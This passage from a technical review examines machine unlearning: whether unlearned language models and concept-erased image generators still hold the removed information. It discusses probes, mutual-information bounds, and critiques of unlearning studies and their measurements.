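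The labels for the sensitive variable may also be wrong. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that most demographic labels in image datasets record what annotators perceived, not what the people in the pictures reported. If a tenth of the labels for a balanced yes-or-no variable were wrong at random, a representation that revealed the true value perfectly would appear to leak only 0.531 bits instead of 1 bit. But annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be random, because annotators judge the same image that the model receives. The model may therefore predict the annotators' impression better than the truth, and then the measured leakage would be too high.

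## Measuring what an unlearned language model still knows

Developers sometimes train a finished language model further to make it forget a subject, which they call machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) treats this as another tradeoff between utility and leakage. It also distinguishes the outcome people use from the object an auditor checks. For a language model, that object could be its outputs, its hidden states or its weights, and I(S;T) can differ greatly between them.

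### Outputs, hidden states and weights

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. When the model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The output layer turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Suppose that a developer tosses a coin to decide whether an invented author comes from Lima or Oslo, and writes the training text accordingly. Let S be the coin. If someone then asks the model a fixed question, the information passes through a chain:

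S → training text → weights → hidden state → output

By the data processing inequality, each stage from weights to hidden states to output holds at most as much information about S as the one before. A model may therefore never state the author's birthplace even though its hidden states reveal it. The hidden states for one question may also reveal nothing while the weights still hold the fact. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with a billion weights can store about 3.6 billion bits, and the birthplace takes only one. Deeb and Roger (2024) found in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that later training can bring back most of the knowledge that unlearning had seemingly removed, so the weights must still have held much of it.

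Measuring I(S;T) for the weights would require many models, because each coin toss and training run gives only one sample. Researchers usually take a single model and vary the question, so S is the correct answer to each question. This is practical but changes what mutual information means, because the question determines the answer. Mutual information is defined for an observer who knows which answer goes with each question, so any hidden state that identifies the question also reveals the answer to that observer, even if the model has never encountered the answer. The studies below use observers with limited abilities, so they do not measure I(S;T) in the strict sense.

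### Information that the output layer ignores

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) analysed how a hidden state can hold information that the output doesn't show. Let T be the last hidden state and Z the next token. The output layer computes a score for every possible token from T and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so moving T in a direction v doesn't affect them if it raises all the scores equally. Reisizadeh and colleagues call v ε-insensitive if moving T one unit in that direction changes all the scores by the same amount, give or take ε.

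Let μ be the average position of T along v for a given value of S. Suppose that T otherwise varies only through noise unrelated to S, and that the noise along v is Gaussian with variance τ². In natural units,

I(S;Z) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

I(S;T) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which equals its variance if μ is Gaussian. The first bound comes from comparing two values of S. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, the token scores under the two values differ by at most ε times the difference in μ. The divergence between the two sets of token probabilities is at most half the square of that bound, and averaging over pairs gives ε²Var(μ). The second bound comes from an observer who sees only the position along v, which is a signal plus Gaussian noise.

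If μ is normally distributed with variance 1, τ² = 1/3 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state contains at least one bit of information about S, while the output reveals at most 0.00014 bits. The value of ε depends only on the output layer, and the lower bound for the hidden state depends only on the layers before it. Training can therefore remove almost all information about S from the output without removing any from the hidden state.

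The second bound is zero when S has a finite number of possible values, because N(μ) is then zero. It is therefore uninformative for a birthplace or a multiple-choice answer. The conclusion still holds in such cases. For example, if μ takes two equally likely values six standard deviations of the noise apart, an observer who guesses the nearer one is wrong 0.13 per cent of the time, so T holds at least 0.98 bits.

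Reisizadeh and colleagues state the first bound for an observer who also knows the context, meaning the prompt and the text so far. That version can't be used to detect forgetting, because the model computes its output from the context alone. Once the context is known, the output adds no information about S, even if the model answers every question correctly. They also assume noise that is independent of the context, but the hidden state is a fixed function of the context. The proof also works without conditioning on the context, which gives the bound above.

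### Reading answers from hidden states

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a variable from a model's hidden states. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained one for each layer, starting from a copy of the model's output layer. They used 80 per cent of the questions about the material to be forgotten for training and the rest for testing. The models had undergone unlearning on one of three benchmarks: TOFU (invented authors), MUSE-News (BBC articles) and WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology).

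One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish (the correct answer is 2005). Three unlearned versions of the same model answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on one of the late layers produced 2005 for all three. On each benchmark, probes generally recovered more than the outputs showed. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) may explain this, as it found that unlearning left the hidden states in the first two thirds of the layers almost unchanged and mainly altered those in the late layers.

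How much the outputs themselves reveal depends on how someone reads them. The table gives scores out of 100 on MUSE-News. NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, and SAM is a variant designed to be harder to reverse. PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, trains the model against probes on several layers while the probes keep improving.

| | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
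| Continues forgotten articles word for word | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Answers questions about them | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| Reveals the answer within 64 attempts | 96.4 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Answers questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

The three unlearned models stopped reciting the articles but still answered many questions about them, and given 64 attempts, they revealed most of what the original model did. They also lost about a quarter of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. On TOFU, PARS lowered the score for the facts it was meant to forget from 26.7 to 13.0, although the paper's introduction describes its forgetting as perfect.

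The probe results lack a comparison with a model that had never seen the forgotten material. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a probe could learn something about an author from the training questions and use it to answer the test questions. Some of the recovered content may therefore come from the probe's own training.

### Comparing the model before and after

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, published in January 2026, choose a different S: whether a given text was part of the material to be forgotten. They compare the hidden state B of the original model with the hidden state T of the unlearned one. Partial information decomposition splits the information that B and T together hold about S into four parts:

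- information that only B provides, which unlearning has removed
- information that only T provides
- "redundant" information, which either of them provides alone
- "synergistic" information, which is available only from both together.

"Redundant" information about S here means information that was in the original model and is still in the unlearned one, so Goel and colleagues call it residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train two logistic regression probes to predict S, one on each model's final hidden states, with a penalty when the probes disagree. The estimate is H(S) minus the probes' average loss.

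These are the results, in bits, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forgotten texts badly, and gradient difference also trains it to predict the retained texts well. SimNPO is a variant of NPO. RMU scrambles the model's hidden states on the forgotten texts.

| | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
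| Removed | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Residual | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten texts had a residual of 0.002 bits, so even RMU left 40 times as much. The residual correlated with the success of an attack that edits hidden states (0.45 to 0.56 across three model families). A standard test for memorised training data correlated less strongly with the attack's success (0.24 to 0.44).

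The removed and residual parts should add up to I(S;B), which depends only on the original model and so should be the same in every column. The paper doesn't print these sums, but they vary by 0.26 bits, more than three times RMU's residual. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the sizes of the parts, since it was the same for all three model families and on MUSE.

RMU does best in this audit but badly in the other study. On TOFU, the chance of extracting an answer the model was meant to forget within 64 attempts rose from 84.3 before RMU to 96.7 after it. On WMDP-Bio, RMU did well when tested with multiple-choice questions and linear probes, but Reisizadeh and colleagues' probes, which generate whole answers, still recovered a lot of the knowledge. These findings are compatible because the two studies measure different things, and a model can lose the trace of which texts it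 was trained on while still knowing what they say.

Even the figure of 0.002 bits measures only the information about S that logistic regression can extract, not the full mutual information. A hidden state usually identifies the text exactly, and the text determines whether it was in the forgotten set. An ideal observer who knew the list of forgotten texts could therefore determine S from the retrained model's hidden states too.

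### Why the true figure is out of reach

No probe's average log loss can be lower than H(S|T), so

I(S;T) ≥ H(S) − loss of the probe

If S has one bit of entropy and the probe's loss on new data is 0.7 bits, the hidden state holds at least 0.3 bits of information about S. A better probe might show that it holds more, but this result doesn't show how much more.

Other estimators face limits too. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, the bound it returns is almost always at most

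2 ln N + 5

in natural units. With 400 samples the limit is about 24 bits, and with a million it is 47. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

To see why, suppose that a variable has so many possible values that hardly any of the rarer ones appears twice in the sample. A variable with only a few times N² values would produce the same pattern of repeats, but its entropy, and therefore its mutual information with anything else, is at most about 2 ln N. A procedure that is reliable for the smaller variable must return a small number for such samples. Samples from the two variables can't be distinguished, so the procedure returns a small number for the larger one as well.

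This theorem does not prevent us from detecting a one-bit secret or a ten-bit answer. It matters more for measuring the utility I(X;T), because a hidden state may hold hundreds of bits about a long text.

Certifying that a model has forgotten S is harder, because it requires an upper bound on I(S;T). Samples alone cannot provide a useful one, even when S is a single bit. Suppose that no hidden state T appears twice in the sample. S could be a fresh coin toss each time, independent of T. Or S could be a function of T, with its value for each possible hidden state chosen in advance by a coin toss. The samples would look the same, but I(S;T) is zero in the first case and one bit in the second. Ruling out the second case requires an assumption about how S depends on T, for example that similar hidden states have similar values of S.

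Estimators that build in such assumptions do well when the assumptions fit. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, using data with known mutual information. None was best overall, and each of the three broad types beat the others on some data. To choose an estimator, an auditor would have to know which kind of data she has, and for hidden states she usually doesn't.

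### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with one who can use only a certain family V of predictors, such as linear ones. The usable information about S in T is

I_V(T → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|T)

where H_V(S|T) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves given T, and H_V(S) is the lowest it achieves without T. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a restricted family, a well-trained probe measures it directly. If the family is simple enough and its forecasts are never too extreme, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

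Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. The coded text holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, but someone who can only read ordinary language can use almost none of it until it is decoded. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, with measures of how much structure and how much randomness an observer with limited computing time finds in the same data.

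A small example shows how completely a probe can fail. Let T consist of two independent fair bits, A and B, and let S be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of A and B. Anyone who knows both bits knows S, so I(S;T) = 1 bit. A linear probe computes a score

r = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B

and gives S = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−r)). Its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−r)) if S is 1 and log₂(1 + e^r) if S is 0. Whether S is 1 or 0, A and B are each 1 half the time, so the average score is the same in both cases. Call it m. Both losses are convex in r, so

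average loss ≥ ½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m) ≥ 1 bit

The probe can do no better than chance, which it achieves with all its weights at zero by forecasting 50 per cent every time, even though the hidden state determines S.

Now suppose that a later layer adds the product AB to the hidden state. Since S = A + B − 2AB, a linear probe can now achieve a loss arbitrarily close to zero. The information usable by linear probes has risen from zero to one bit, while the mutual information has stayed at one bit. A nonlinear probe would have recovered S even without AB, just as nonlinear classifiers can recover information that linear erasers leave in embeddings. But more powerful probes fail on other secrets. If S is the parity of 30 independent fair bits, any 29 of them are independent of S, so a probe has to combine all 30.

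Linear probes can also miss information that remains in a trained network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop outputting one feature. They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random input with the feature higher than a random input without it (0.5 is chance). After further training on the other 15 outputs, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.508. A probe made of decision trees still reached 0.718 on the same hidden states, so they still contained information about the feature. Adding a little noise to the hidden states reduced the decision-tree probe's AUROC to 0.506.

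### When a model looks closer to the frontier than it is

Researchers may want to show that a learned model is close to the frontier, and so that the theoretical bound is tight in practice. If they measure leakage with a probe, they may underestimate it and plot the model below its true position. In the XOR example, releasing both bits gives two bits of utility and leaks one bit about S. A linear probe would measure the leakage as zero, which is impossible at that utility. The mistake is obvious in this example because the frontier is known, but nobody knows the frontier for a language model, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed.

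Measuring leakage from outputs can also make the capability tax look too small. In some of Samanta and colleagues' networks, two independent features pointed opposite ways along the same direction of the hidden state. Removing that direction erased the unwanted feature but more than doubled the error on the other, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output to suppress the unwanted feature left the other feature's error unchanged, so judging by its outputs, the network appeared to have forgotten without any loss of capability. But restoring a single number in its output layer raised the AUROC for the unwanted feature from 0.504 to 0.820.

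The choice of what to forget can have the same effect. TOFU and MUSE-News test facts that researchers have recently added to a model by fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) notes that a model can forget such facts without losing any earlier knowledge, because it lacked them before fine-tuning. For knowledge from the original training, the paper proves under certain assumptions that forgetting always causes some collateral loss. A small loss from forgetting recently added facts is therefore weak evidence that a model could forget a subject such as virology with little loss.

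The chain rule, which gave the lower bound on the capability tax, also provides a partial check on a probe. If a model predicts a target Y from T with a given average log loss, then

I(S;T) ≥ I(S;Y) − loss on Y

Suppose that the diagnosis S and clinic attendance Y share 0.531 bits, and that a model predicts Y with a loss of 0.2 bits. Its representation then holds at least 0.331 bits about S, so a probe that finds only 0.1 bits has missed at least 0.231. The check is useful only if the model predicts Y well and Y is closely related to S. Otherwise the loss on Y exceeds I(S;Y), and the bound is negative.

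## Removing an object from an image generator

Training an image generator to stop drawing horses may also make it worse at drawing donkeys. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that such damage is unavoidable when the model represents the two animals in similar ways. They state a lower bound on the damage, based on distances between hidden states rather than bits of information, and compare thirteen removal methods with it.

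### Measuring the overlap

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4, a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of 50 steps to produce an image. The prompt steers this process through cross-attention layers. Wang and colleagues record the output of one such layer at step 25 and average it over all image positions, which gives one vector T(x) for each prompt x.

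The region of a concept such as "dog" is the set of vectors from prompts whose images show a dog, enlarged to include every point within a distance ρ. Let A be the enlarged region of the target, and let B be the enlarged regions of all other concepts taken together. The overlap coefficient is

κ = vol(A ∩ B) / vol(A)

At κ = 0 the target shares no space with any other concept, and at κ = 1 every point in its region also belongs to another concept.

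Nobody can compute these volumes in hundreds of dimensions, so the paper estimates κ from 50 prompts per concept, which differ only in the concept's name:

1. Take ten candidate relatives of the target and three unrelated concepts, such as cactus. Keep as neighbours the candidates whose average vector is close to the target's.
2. Set ρ to the median distance between two of the target's own vectors.
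3. Count the share of the target's vectors that lie within ρ of any neighbour's vector.

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

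The number of neighbours matters little. Mares alone cover 78 per cent of the horse vectors, adding ponies raises this to 81 per cent, and the other five neighbours add nothing. Each of castle's six neighbours covers 5 to 12 per cent.

The estimates depend on where in the network the vectors come from. Castle's κ is 0.77 at step 10 instead of 0.27, and it ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers. The order of the five targets changes less, and Wang and colleagues rely only on the order.

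### The bound and its proof

Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. (Here ε is a probability, not a leakage in bits.) Let γ be the average distance by which the edit moves T(x) for prompts about other concepts. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** If a change of prompt or an edit moves the vector by a distance d, the probability that the image shows a given concept changes by at most L·d.
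- **Minimum movement.** An edit that removes the target moves every vector in the target's region by at least some distance Δ > 0.

The conclusion is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

So if κ is above zero, an edit that removes the target completely must also move the vectors of other concepts. The proof has three steps:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target with certainty. Afterwards it does so with probability at most ε. By smoothness, a change of 1 − ε requires a movement of at least (1 − ε)/L. This value can serve as Δ, so the second assumption follows from the first.
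2. A share κ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts. The paper assumes that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts land in this shared part, and that the edit moves their vectors by at least Δ too.
3. The average movement for other concepts is therefore at least κΔ, which gives the bound.

### Thirteen methods

For each target, Wang and colleagues generated images from direct prompts that named it and from indirect prompts that only suggested it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack". They also generated images of its neighbours and of unrelated concepts. A version of CLIP assigned each image one of 65 labels. Erasure is the percentage of images from the direct prompts that CLIP did not label as the target. Neighbour preservation is accuracy on the neighbours, as a percentage of the original model's. The table gives averages over the five targets for seven of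 the methods.

| Method | How it works | Erasure | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | calculates new cross-attention weights directly | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | changes the prompt's embedding each time someone uses the model | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | trains the model to treat the target's name like a neutral prompt | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | retrains only the neurons most associated with the target | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
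| AdvUnlearn | trains against prompts that try to bring the target back | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SLD | steers each step away from the target | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| STEREO | finds inputs that bring the target back and suppresses all the directions they use | 98.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

(The paper prints 99.8 for STEREO's erasure, but its five separate figures average 98.5.)

No method scored above both 90 on erasure and 80 on neighbour preservation overall, but these thresholds are arbitrary and TRUST missed by less than four points. Two methods passed both thresholds when the target was castle. SEOT scored 98.0 on erasure and 98.2 on preservation, and AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1.

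Each method also has only one point per target, usually with the settings its inventors recommended. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared two methods on a model that answers questions about pictures. RMU was clearly better than the other method at one learning rate and far worse at a rate five times higher. The thirteen points therefore don't show how good a tradeoff each method could reach with other settings.

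The bound predicts more damage at higher κ when erasure is equally strong. STEREO fits this prediction, with neighbour preservation falling from 31.96 on castle to 27.60 on cat, 14.71 on horse, 13.75 on bear and 1.81 on dog. AdvUnlearn's neighbour preservation falls in the same order, from 83.1 to 63.1. ESD does not fit, since it preserved neighbours best on dog (93.5), but it erased only 75 per cent there, so its results do not compare damage at equal erasure.

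Five more targets have κ values between those of castle and the animals: snake (0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83). Averaged over four methods, neighbour preservation falls as κ rises, but only from 65.0 to 58.8, and erasure varied from 32 to 100 per cent. ESD passed both thresholds on snake. STEREO gives a cleaner comparison because it erased at least 93 per cent on every target. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and STEREO's neighbour preservation is −0.81. This is fairly strong evidence that κ predicts which of STEREO's removals do the most damage to neighbours.

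The evidence from other generators is more limited. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, ESD preserved 90.9 per cent of the neighbours' accuracy when the target was cat (κ = 0.65), 85.0 per cent for castle (0.72) and 77.1 per cent for dog (0.92). Preservation fell as κ rose, as predicted, but there were only three targets. On FLUX, which has a different architecture, ESD preserved only 36 to 41 per cent of the neighbours' accuracy, but at least 95 per cent for unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues could not test the role of κ on FLUX because their substitute estimate of it was close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

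### Does STEREO reach the bound?

The paper also measures γ more directly, as the distance STEREO moved the neighbours' vectors. This distance was 75.9 for castle, 233 to 241 for cat, horse and bear, and 257.0 for dog. Wang and colleagues then assume that these distances equal the bound and solve for L. The values of L lie between 0.0032 and 0.0035, a spread of 7.8 per cent, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound.

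The small spread supports the idea that movement is proportional to κ, but it does not show that the bound is tight. If STEREO had moved every neighbour ten times as far as the bound requires, the same calculation would give a tenth of the true L, and the results would be just as uniform.

Even the evidence for proportionality comes mostly from castle. The four animals have similar κ and similar movements, and among them the values inferred from ESD are nearly as uniform (0.0036 to 0.0039). The calculation also combines κ from a middle layer with movements from a later one. The paper's sensitivity check includes estimates of κ for the later layer: 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat and 0.76 for dog. With those estimates, the inferred L is no longer close to constant, ranging from 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle.

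The researchers also estimated L separately by changing prompts, for example by replacing "horse" with "stallion", "pony" or "castle", and comparing the change in probability with the movement of the vector. The highest ratio was about 0.174, roughly fifty times the inferred value. With that L, the bound for dog would be about 5, against a measured movement of 257. However, the bound and the measured movement are not in the same units, because 0.174 comes from averaged vectors in the middle layer and 257 from unaveraged ones in the later layer. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller slope near the target's region, but the proof requires an L that holds for every prompt, which means the largest slope.

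The results for cat are evidence against a tight bound. AdvUnlearn erased cats more completely than STEREO, with 100 per cent erasure on direct prompts compared with 93, and it produced no cats from indirect prompts. Yet it moved the neighbours by only 110.5, compared with 234.2 for STEREO. If the same L applies to both methods, STEREO moved the neighbours more than twice as far as the bound requires. But if each edited model has its own L, the bound can't be used to compare methods.

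The paper leaves SEOT out of these measurements because SEOT's changes did not measurably reach the later layer, but SEOT still kept castles out of 98 per cent of images. Under the smoothness assumption, an unchanged vector cannot produce a different image, so the assumption seems to fail at this layer for at least one of the thirteen methods.

Moreover, the distance an edit moves the neighbours doesn't determine how much it damages them. For dog, ESD moved the neighbours by 235.4 and preserved 93.5 per cent of their accuracy, while STEREO moved them by 257.0 and preserved only 1.8 per cent. Smoothness limits how much the output can change for a given movement, but doesn't require it to change. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound only on how far the vectors move, and an edit could satisfy it without spoiling any pictures of donkeys.

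### From shared volume to shared probability

The second step of the proof is the weakest. κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy, but γ is an average over prompts about the other concepts. The proof therefore depends on the probability q that such a prompt lands in the shared part, and it assumes that q is at least κ.

Wang and colleagues say that this holds when vectors are spread roughly evenly over each region, but it need not. Dog has five neighbours among the 64 other labels in the experiment. If the other 59 concepts do not overlap with dog, at most 5/64 of the prompts about other concepts can land in the shared part. So q is at most 0.08, while κ is 0.89. Averaging over neighbours alone would raise q, but q and κ would still differ. A small region inside a much larger one has κ = 1, although few of the larger concept's prompts land in it.

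The paper's measurements for horse show how much this matters. With averaged vectors from the middle layer, which match the estimate L = 0.174, STEREO moved neighbours by about 9.0 and unrelated concepts by 2.1. It still drew horses for 7.5 per cent of indirect prompts. Using that figure for ε, the bound requires an average movement of

0.81 × 0.925 / 0.174 = 4.3

If seven of the 64 other concepts moved by 9.0 and the rest by 2.1, the average would be only 2.9. The true average may be higher, since other animals probably moved further than cars and castles. But the stated bound could still easily be false for the average used in the theorem.

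The 7.5 per cent figure is also an average over prompts, but ε is defined by the worst prompt. If even one prompt always produces a horse, then ε = 1 and the bound is zero.

The second step has another gap. The proof shows that vectors in the target's original region must move, and then extends this to every point within ρ of that region. Smoothness allows a weaker version of the extension. Suppose that a donkey prompt has a vector within ρ of a horse prompt's vector. The original model must then draw a horse for the donkey prompt with probability at least 1 − Lρ. After the edit this probability is at most ε, so the vector has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L − ρ. With both corrections, the bound becomes

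γ ≥ q · [(1 − ε)/L − ρ]

whenever the bracket is positive. If Lρ is small, the donkey prompts that cause the cost are ones for which the original model nearly always drew a horse, so the edit was supposed to change them. If Lρ is close to 1 or larger, the bound says nothing.

The geometric bound depends on the coordinates of one network, whereas the lower bound for one target depends only on the joint distribution of the data. For example, doubling the length of every vector doubles γ and halves L without changing any image. Because γ is the distance from an existing model, the bound does not limit what a differently trained model could do.

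### Is a labrador a neighbour or a dog?

All five of dog's neighbours are dogs. An edit that removes dogs completely would also remove labradors, so STEREO's score of 1.81 may largely reflect success in removing dogs. The scores don't show this because CLIP gives each image a single label, and a picture of a labrador counts as "labrador", not "dog". The same problem affects snake, fish and tree, whose listed neighbours are all kinds of snake, fish and tree. The problem is less severe for horse. Donkeys alone cover 41 per cent of the horse vectors, so κ would be at least 0.41 even if donkey, zebra and mule were the only neighbours.

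*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite rule and counts every subclass as part of the concept, so a model without "vehicle" should not draw cars or red cars. By this standard, the methods tested removed too little. After they removed a broad class, the models still drew its subclasses in more than 80 per cent of cases across six categories.

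But some of the damage is real under either rule. Saha and colleagues applied six methods, including UCE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, and found that accuracy on concepts outside the erased class fell from 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent. The losses were largest for the concepts most similar to the target. In one example, removing "red car" also spoiled pictures of red buses.

### Varying the entanglement on purpose

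Dogs and castles differ in many ways besides overlap, so comparing them cannot show that overlap causes the damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the removal methods fixed and changed only the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia text. The forget domain was biology, about 3.7 per cent of the text. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent domain, and everything else was the retain domain.

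To separate biology from the rest, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for it. During the special phase of training, biology articles changed only the weights in this reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to do without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. The six models spent the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their training in this phase, and all of them kept the reserved part afterwards.

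Three measures of the distance between the domains' hidden states confirmed that biology became more separate as the special phase lengthened. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods, WGA, WDR and RMU, to every model, with four to six settings per method and five random seeds. WGA trains the model to predict biology badly and other text well. WDR trains it on the retained text while pushing its weights away from their starting values. To hold the amount of forgetting fixed, they compared how much the loss on retained text had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

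| Method | Cost in the ordinary model compared with the most separated models | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as high | the models form the same two groups in cost as in separation |
| RMU | about 4 times as high | the model with 20 per cent special training does as well as the separated ones |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as high | the standard errors overlap |

The ratio under WGA was again about four for the adjacent domain, which none of the methods tried to protect. WDR gave the same order but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order.

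The experiment shows that the change in training made removal less damaging. It is less certain that reduced overlap was the reason, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed other properties as well. The special phase also concentrates biology in a few weights, and an edit to a few weights might do less damage even if the hidden states overlapped as much as before. The exception under RMU also suggests that something besides the measured overlap matters, because that model was still in the entangled group. Separating the two explanations would require models that differ in overlap but store biology in equally many weights. Still, under WGA, the models fall into the same two groups whether they are sorted by separation or by damage. This makes overlap a plausible cause and is better evidence than a correlation across targets.

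Removing knowledge from a model can damage its other abilities even when one measure shows little overlap between them. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) found that only about 8 per cent of the dimensions in the late attention layers of four language models were needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation for harmless questions from hazardous fields. He then restricted the edits to the other 92 per cent. In one model, Granite, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but accuracy on a general exam also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3 per cent. In the other three models, neither score changed much. The exam covers 57 subjects and may rely on directions that the harmless questions did not use, so finding many unused directions for one domain is little evidence that other domains don't use them.

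### Overlap in the data and overlap in a model

Two subjects can overlap in the data, when facts about one help to predict the other. They can also overlap in a trained model, when it happens to use the same weights or hidden states for both. Only overlap in the data limits every method and model; better training might avoid overlap that comes from the model.

κ measures overlap in a model. Castles and palaces are equally alike whichever generator draws them, but castle's κ is 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL. Wang and colleagues also applied their estimator to the text encoders, the networks that turn a prompt into numbers. In SDXL's encoder, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with others. In one of FLUX's encoders, none of the five main targets overlapped with its neighbours at all. The damage varies just as much. When ESD removed dogs, it erased between 75 and 78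 per cent on all three generators, but it preserved 93.5 per cent of the neighbours' accuracy on Stable Diffusion v1.4, 77.1 on SDXL and 35.6 on FLUX.

Which concepts are neighbours may be more stable across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 pictures and their captions. Larger models showed more agreement on which items are close together, but agreement on the actual distances was much weaker. When shared neighbours also had to be at closely matching distances, only about 6 per cent of the agreement score remained. The closeness of horses to donkeys may therefore reflect the world, or at least the data people collect, but κ, the share of the horse region within a given distance of a donkey, probably depends on the model.

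Forgetting raises a model's loss on the text it should retain, and the Wikipedia experiment allows a rough estimate of how much of that increase is due to the data. All six models learned from the same articles, so any increase that the data make unavoidable applies to all of them. Under WGA, the increase in the most separated models was a quarter of that in the ordinary one. The data can therefore account for at most about a quarter of the ordinary model's increase, provided that the separated models predicted the retained text equally well before forgetting. This condition matters because Wybitul and colleagues measure each increase from the model's own starting loss. If a model had already lost some general ability during the special training, the measured increase would leave out that damage.

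How much the data limits the removal of an object from an image generator depends on the goal. If the goal is only that users never see a horse, a developer can leave the generator unchanged and discard every image in which a classifier detects one. This loses donkey images only when the classifier mistakes a donkey for a horse. The theorem doesn't apply to this filter, because it changes the output and leaves the vectors unchanged. If the goal is for the model to contain little information about horses, a filter doesn't help, and the information that horses and donkeys share limits how much can be removed without losing information about donkeys. A developer who leaves horses out of the training data faces the same limit, but avoids the overlap between horses and donkeys in an already trained model.

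## From one variable to a whole domain: what the theory predicts about cost

When a developer wants a language model to know little about virology, the sensitive variable S covers much more than a diagnosis or the presence of a horse. The data X are now a training corpus, and the representation T is the trained model. The developer usually divides the corpus into excluded texts, E, and retained texts, D, and trains the model on D alone. The target W is a new text on a subject where the model should still do well. S is harder to define, because "virology" can mean at least three different things.

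### The label, the facts and the skill

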